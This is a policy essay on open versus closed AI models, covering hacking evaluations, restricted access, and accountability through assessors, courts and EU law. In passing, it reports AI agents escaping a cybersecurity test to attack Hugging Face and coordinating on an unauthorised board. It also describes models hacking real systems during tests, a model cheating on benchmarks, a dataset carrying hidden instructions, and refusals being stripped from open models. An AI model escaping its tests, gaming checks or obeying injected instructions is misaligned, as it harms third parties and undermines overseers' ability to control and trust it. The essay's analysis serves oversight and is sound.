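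These ratings also apply only for a limited time. A closed developer can control who uses its model for as long as its security holds, but it can keep a dangerous ability from the public only until somebody publishes another model with that ability. For hacking in 2026, that took between four and seven months.

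## Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

A delay of a few months before anyone can download a model with a new hacking ability protects people only if defenders use that time to repair their systems. Once the delay ends, attackers and defenders have similar tools, and much depends on which side can do more with them.

### When publication helps defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, examined the same problem for research papers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing a discovery can show attackers a new method, but it can also prompt other people to work on a defence. Which effect is larger depends mainly on these questions:

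- Would attackers and defenders have acquired the knowledge anyway?
- Can they understand it and put it to use?
- How many more people will look for a defence once the knowledge is public?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Most considerations favour publishing a flaw in a web browser. Many engineers can work on a fix, a fix is usually possible, and an automatic update can deliver it to most users within days. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, and warned that AI might not work the same way. For instance, a program that imitates a relative's voice on the phone exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

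Model weights also take less skill to use than papers. Turning a paper on browser security into an attack takes training, but someone with a capable model can ask it to do the work. This helps both unskilled criminals and defenders such as the only technician at a small hospital.

### What happens as both sides improve

Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In a land invasion, for example, if both armies are small, the defender cannot cover the whole border, and an attacker with a few more troops can get through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the entire border, further growth on both sides favours defence. They found the same pattern in a simple model of software flaws, where growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

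A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same probability p of finding any one of them, and the defender immediately repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can break in if it has found at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of this is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

When the attacker and defender each find 10% of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time. The success rate rises to 94% when each side finds 50% of the flaws, then falls to 61% at 90% and 9% at 99%.

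Supporters of wide access can hope that AI will soon bring software to the safe end of this curve. But the model assumes a fixed number of flaws and instant repairs, while in practice programmers keep adding code and many users install updates late. Nobody has measured where software is on the curve now. The thousands of flaws people found with AI in 2026 suggest that defenders had been missing a great many.

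In the same model, if a head start lets defenders find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find only 50%, the chance of a break-in drops from 94% to 40%. In computer security, then, who gets a new AI model first may matter as much as whether everyone eventually gets it.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK institute published its first analysis of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compared them with earlier closed ones.

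The first part had 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person without security training, 8 as needing an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest as somewhere in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

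The second part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was already behind the leading models when it was released.

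AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. American testers using a different method found a similar gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers, who can try thousands of targets and need only some attempts to succeed, but they also let defenders scan their own code more often.

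AISI said it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and considered the network results weaker evidence. A model that stalled halfway through a network might have lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The networks had no security staff defending them, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Above all, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

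The next test of that was in July, when UK AISI / CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts on the same network. The table compares Kimi K3's results with those of other models.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
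| Best American models in the July comparison | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The figures for Mythos Preview come from an earlier AISI evaluation, in which it became the first model to complete the attack. Three months later, an open model had completed the attack once. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

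### Building working exploits

Finding a flaw is often much easier than exploiting it. ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is given the patch for each flaw and tries to crash the program, then read and alter its memory, then control what it does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

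Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the strongest closed models reached it on average for 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall score, which includes partial progress, was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In its account of the benchmark, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved code execution on 21 of the flaws and that no other model tested in the same way had achieved it on any. So in July, no open model available to the public could reliably do the most dangerous part of this work.

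Blog Donweb, covering Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 separately on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

Other testers also found a large improvement. In an evaluation published on 30 October, the AI safety institute at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice that of the previous model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, an AI security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best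 result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3's rank depends on the test. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and that this was higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking the rules of some tests, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A benchmark that does not check for cheating may overstate a model's skill.

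These results show a problem with treating the gap as a steady number of months. On one ability, open models went from no successes in July to nearly matching April's leading closed model in August. A security team that had planned around Kimi K3's results would have had about a month before a much stronger model was free to download.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Criminals have to choose targets, hide, steal data and collect money, and a shortage of exploits often isn't their main obstacle. Saxe expects private AI agents to matter more because they can help with all these stages, letting one person supervise a team of agents that break into a network and extend their access across it. If Saxe is right, benchmarks of exploit-building miss much of how open models can help criminals, and GLM-5.2 was already capable enough to be useful to them.

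### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. In Anthropic's earlier test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Firefox's developers had already patched these flaws, but the same skill would work on unpatched ones.

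Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limiting access to a few major technology companies. Such companies maintain widely used software, so a repair by one of them can protect millions of people who never had access to the model. The partners had nearly five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model that anyone could download.

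They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time, which is strong evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws. However, the count comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many machines now have the fixes. Finding flaws may no longer be the slowest step. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws, because AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

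Some people doubted that Anthropic needed to restrict Mythos Preview at all. Epoch AI relays their argument that GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of hacking tests and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions about wide access. But people used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's servers, with filters and monitoring, so its launch is poor evidence about what would happen if anyone could run such a model without those safeguards.

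A Lawfare commentary goes further and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from attackers "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as strong as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should concentrate on securing government and company systems. This is probably right over several years, since every hacking ability so far has spread. But a delay of a few months is still useful for securing those systems. If the partners had got Mythos Preview on the same day as everyone else, attackers could have been looking for the same 10,000 flaws at the same time.

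Glasswing's main weakness is that only invited partners can use its model. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital with its own software, has to wait for others to find flaws in that software or look for them with a weaker model. Adding partners would help these people, but access could leak from each new one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing them. Newspapers and commentators then reported that closed American models had refused to help Hugging Face, which had used a Chinese open model instead.

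Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack in which closed models' filters hindered the defenders. The attackers uploaded a dataset containing hidden instructions that made one of the company's machines run their code. They then collected passwords and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the intrusion. To analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with AI, staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. They first tried leading closed models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

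Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. The stolen passwords and attack code stayed on machines the company controlled. It advises other defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves.

This is a real drawback of closed models, and it affects the people that safeguards are supposed to protect. GLM-5.2's looser refusals probably helped. In CAISI's tests, it refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that came without such wording. A model that behaves like this is equally convenient for an investigator with a log full of attack code and a criminal who avoids stating a motive.

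Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which is a reason for some caution, but it didn't use the incident to attack its competitors. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and sent its findings to the providers, who could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance and loosening the filters for them. Privacy would remain a problem, since a victim would still have to send stolen passwords and attack code to another company during a crisis.

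The case also supports a narrower conclusion than some advocates of openness have drawn from it. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but was still good enough to analyse the log. Defenders who need a private model for emergencies may therefore be well served by one that trails the frontier, so their need doesn't require anyone to publish the strongest models immediately. But when defenders search for unknown flaws before an attacker finds them, a weaker model may miss what a stronger one would catch.

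### Biology

Dario Amodei's post for Anthropic gives biology as its main example of attack outpacing defence. Much of the case for this example depends on how hard it is to get a defence to everyone who needs it, which is the last question on Shevlane and Dafoe's list.

Covid-19 shows how long it can take to protect people even after a vaccine has been designed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The United States authorised the first vaccines in December, after trials run at unprecedented speed, and many people in poorer countries waited another year or more for a dose. AI could have shortened the design stage, but testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the time. An attacker would also face slow physical work, but would have to produce only one dangerous batch, whereas defenders have to reach billions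 of people.

It is far less certain whether today's models give attackers much help. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using a language model and the internet, others only the internet. Judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Models soon improved on written tests. In 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SecureBio published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities.

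A language model that does well on a test doesn't necessarily make a novice competent in a laboratory. In a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026, the organisation Active Site gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. About 5% of the group with language models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

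This is the best direct evidence available on novices, and it counts against the view that a chatbot can turn anyone into a virologist. It is weaker evidence about the danger in late 2026, because participants used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than current ones. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also did not include people with some laboratory training, who may gain more.

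CAISI tested whether open models answer dangerous questions at all. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would be much use to an attacker. It does show that even before anyone tampers with GLM-5.2's refusals, they give less protection in this area than the American models' refusals do.

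Critics of Amodei's argument point out that society has other defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, although not all of them do. Masks, better ventilation and sewage monitoring work against many diseases, including new ones, so defenders could prepare these measures years ahead. A pandemic would also harm the attackers' families and followers, which should deter nearly everyone.

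A failed attack in 1993 is evidence for both sides. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, laboratories and a wish to kill large numbers of people, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, largely because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Critics can cite this as proof that biological weapons are hard to make even for a well-funded group. But the cult failed because it lacked expertise, which a good model could supply. The attack also shows that the deterrent does not work on everybody.

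Restricting access hinders defenders less in biology than in computer security. Nearly every organisation with a website has to defend itself against hackers, so millions of people could make good use of a strong hacking model. Far fewer need one that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and most of them work at laboratories and health agencies that a developer could identify and approve. The evidence that AI helps attackers is still much stronger for hacking than for biology, but a developer can justify withholding dangerous biological abilities on weaker evidence because doing so hinders fewer defenders.

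### What a few months' delay is worth

A simple calculation shows how the value of a capability gap varies between fields. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from measurements. Suppose defenders gain a new ability on a certain day, attackers gain it L months later, and in the meantime defenders fix weaknesses at random moments, after a mean wait of m months. The share of weaknesses that they have still not fixed when attackers catch up is:

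exp(−L/m)

The table applies this to a field where fixes are quick, as they can be in software, and one where they are slow, as they may be in biology.

| Mean time to a fix | Still unfixed after a 4-month gap | Still unfixed after an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 7% |
| 24 months | 85% | 72% |

Where fixes take three months on average, a four-month gap lets defenders fix about three-quarters of the weaknesses, and an eight-month gap leaves only about 7% unfixed. Where fixes take two years, even an eight-month gap leaves most weaknesses unfixed, and defenders would need 64 months, more than five years, to get down to 7%. A gap of the size measured in 2026 can therefore give valuable protection against hacking but do little about pandemics.

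Delay still helps in slow fields. With these numbers, once the gap exceeds about seven months, an additional month achieves more in the slow field than in the fast one, because the fast one has little left to fix. But a delay meant to protect against biological attack would have to last years, and closed developers have not kept an ability to themselves for nearly that long. Removing the dangerous knowledge from published models, or building defences that work against many diseases, looks more promising than hoping for a longer lead.

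The formula is too optimistic about software because it assumes that every weakness has the same chance of being fixed each month. Some owners install updates within days, while others ignore them for years. If 90% of machines get a fix after 20 days on average and the other 10% after 24 months, the mean is still about three months, but 9% remain unfixed after four months and 7% after eight. Few more machines get fixed in the second four months because most of the remaining ones belong to people who hardly ever update. A longer gap would help these people less than automatic updates or a legal duty to install fixes.

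The calculation also assumes that defenders start work on the first day. If a company keeps a new hacking model entirely to itself, nobody else can use it to fix vulnerabilities in the months before an open model catches up. For the lead to protect people, the developer has to give defenders early access, which means sharing the model far beyond its own staff.

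## Who can be held to account?

Like most safety measures at a closed developer, early access for defenders depends on the company's decisions, and the public usually has to rely on the company's account of those decisions. Publishing the weights reduces that reliance, but the developer can then no longer fix problems with the released model. Accountability has four parts, and open and closed development are strong on different ones.

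| Part of accountability | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: outsiders can find out what happened | The developer decides what they see, unless a court or regulator compels it to show more | Anyone can test the finished model, but its development and private uses stay hidden |
| Answerability: someone identifiable has to explain it | One company runs the model and keeps the records | The developer answers for the release; whoever altered, hosted or used a copy shares the responsibility for later harm |
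| Sanction: someone can make that party pay or stop | Courts and regulators can, if the company is within their reach | The same holds for the developer, but the makers of altered copies are often anonymous |
| Correction: someone can put the fault right | The developer can repair or withdraw the model for every user | The developer can publish a better version, but the old copies remain |

For sanctions, a developer's location matters as much as its openness. Nvidia and Meta publish weights, and an American court can reach them as easily as it can reach OpenAI. Z.ai and Moonshot would be hard for that court to reach even if they kept their models closed.

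### Break-ins during tests

The public learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, and OpenAI later admitted that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

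Other companies soon reported similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed to CNN in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

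Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among critics' complaints a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Members of Congress who read only the letter would have been told of a configuration problem, and they would have needed Anthropic's own records to challenge that account.

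Publishing the weights would not have revealed these incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Weights contain no log of what earlier versions did. An open-weight developer can therefore be as secretive about its tests as a closed one, and outsiders learn of an accident only if a victim, an employee or the company reports it.

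Anthropic's August risk report disclosed another failure that outsiders could hardly have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but it did so about four months after the gap closed.

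### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's report alone.

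Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models lacked the ability to do more harm. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

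Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report. It contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples weakened one of the supports for the report's conclusion without overturning it, and readers of the public version had no way to know that. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers relied on the report and did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

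In November, METR had far more access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic had announced in October that six METR staff would get access much like that of employees, and that the company could not veto their reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

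*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

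Companies use thresholds such as a factor of two to decide when to tighten their precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its August report lists a change to the one for automated research.

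SE Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, doubts that any of this amounts to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that a safeguard is weak but cannot order Anthropic to improve it.

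### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses an agreed subject, working partly inside OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it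 independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has narrower terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

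That last restriction is serious because the model that attacked Hugging Face was experimental. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it would tell the committee but not the public.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

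The terms are still better than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. If an assessor can describe what a company withheld, readers have a reason to give the rest of the assessment less weight.

### The three dismissals

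Employees know things that no assessor has thought to ask about, so their freedom to speak affects how much outsiders can learn. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

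Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from public evidence, because it concerns confidential information. A company that guards valuable model weights has good reason to punish careless disclosure, but the same rules can also protect it from embarrassment. Whatever the company's motive, employees who hear of the case may hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem. The approved lists and formal confirmations in the November agreements do little to reassure them, and an independent reporting channel with legal protection for those who use it would do more.

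### Courts and regulators

Government bodies have powers that an invited assessor lacks. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case shows how a closed developer is answerable, because California could identify the company that built the agents, ran them and kept their records. The case is at an early stage, so it is not yet known whether a court will impose a penalty.

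The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it may be better at establishing whether a company misled customers than whether it ran a reckless test.

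An inquiry of this kind can also reveal more information, because a company may refuse an assessor's request for a document but cannot lawfully ignore a valid subpoena. However, investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, and the agency may keep what it learns confidential. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption in the EU AI Act puts tests of unreleased models outside the Act entirely.

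### What outsiders can learn from an open model

Nobody needs the developer's permission to test published weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 even sooner after its launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but marks its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models as "No company involvement".

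Outsiders' freedom to test an open model matters most when the developer has not tested it. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. Outsiders could do their own, but only after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer prevent the release. They also had to find the money and hardware themselves. A developer that skips safety tests therefore leaves the cost of testing to people its model may harm.

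Published weights also reveal little about how a company made a model or what it knew about the risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, safety work and users. In the December 2025 update, by a team led by Stanford University researchers, the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies. Among companies that publish weights, IBM scored 95, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below the average.

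Closed developers also scored poorly. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The company had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users. IBM's score shows that a company can release its model weights and also be open about its conduct.

### Who answers for an altered copy

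Suppose that a Chinese company publishes a model, an anonymous person removes its refusals, an American website hosts the new version, and a criminal in another country uses it to rob a bank. The criminal is responsible but may be impossible to find. The original developer can say that someone else changed the model, and the website can say that it hosts thousands of models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which disclaims liability for anything that results from using the model.

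Tse and colleagues point out that, after publication, a developer cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. This is a practical obstacle to any such case, and it makes harm harder to remedy as well as to prevent.

The developer is still responsible for publishing the model, because it could foresee that people would remove the refusals. A court or regulator can ask whether the developer tested an altered version before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and how serious the results were. That is fairer than asking whether it controlled every copy, because no open-weight developer can do that.

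### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open general-purpose models. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers also have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it.

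This allowance disappears when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in training

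DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures give an estimated training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An efficiently trained open model can therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, although the European Commission can classify it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

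The rules are weakest for modified copies of models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider, with duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals in about 2,200 GPU-hours, whereas DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3. The threshold exempts thousands of small companies that adapt models for harmless purposes, but someone who strips out a model's safeguards and shares the result would almost never meet it either.

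The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the provider to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawing a closed model ends its use, but an order to withdraw an open model could only stop the provider from distributing it in Europe, and people would keep the copies they already had.

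### Forking as a remedy

If the people in charge of an open-source project abuse their position, users can copy the code and continue the project without them. Programmers call this forking, and supporters of open source have long pointed to it as a remedy that needs no court. Customers of a closed product usually have to accept what its owner gives them. In an online debate about fifteen years ago, one participant applied this argument to advanced AI, saying that open development was less likely to leave a corrupt organisation in control of the best systems. The participant's example was LibreOffice, which developers of the office software OpenOffice had recently started from the same code because they feared that its new owner, Oracle, would exploit users.

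This participant also cited the software industry's record, in which many of the worst abuses seemed to come from closed vendors. Another participant objected that this had the causality backwards, because organisations that intend to abuse their users don't open their work in the first place. In that case, the good record of open projects would reflect the kind of people who choose openness and wouldn't be evidence that openness restrains them.

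The reply was that users who can leave are harder to exploit, as LibreOffice showed. The objection defeats the argument from the industry's record, but users still have this protection with models a developer has already published, though not with its future models. When Meta made Muse Spark available only through an interface, users could keep the Llama models they had, but they could not fork the new one.

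Another objection was that forking lets people avoid running bad software themselves but doesn't stop somebody else from running a harmful AI. The defender of open source answered that people who have a capable system can anticipate attacks and build defences, while people without one are at the mercy of whoever has one. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its intruders fits this reply. But the strength of the argument depends on the kind of attack, as the contrast between hacking and biology shows. Even a successful defence would leave the owner of the harmful system unpunished and still in control of it.

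Forking a model is also harder than forking a program. Volunteers could fine-tune GLM-5.3 to change its behaviour and run it on rented computers. But training a comparable successor would take a great deal of money, and Z.ai has not published all the data and methods they would need. Their version would be useful for a while and then fall behind, so the threat of a fork puts less pressure on an AI company than it put on Oracle.

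### How far access can replace publication

An assessor with good access to a developer is better placed to find out how the company behaves than an outsider with the published weights. Access can reveal training records, monitoring logs and the behaviour of unreleased models, which the weights would not. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by reading internal material. Access also allows assessors to study the permissions and isolated environments around a model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that a model's safety increasingly depends on these.

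An outsider who can test an open model without the developer's permission is more independent than an evaluator who relies on the developer for access. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had ten working days with the model. Its summary of the tests relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text. Access also tends to go to people whose work suits the developer. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access for research on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

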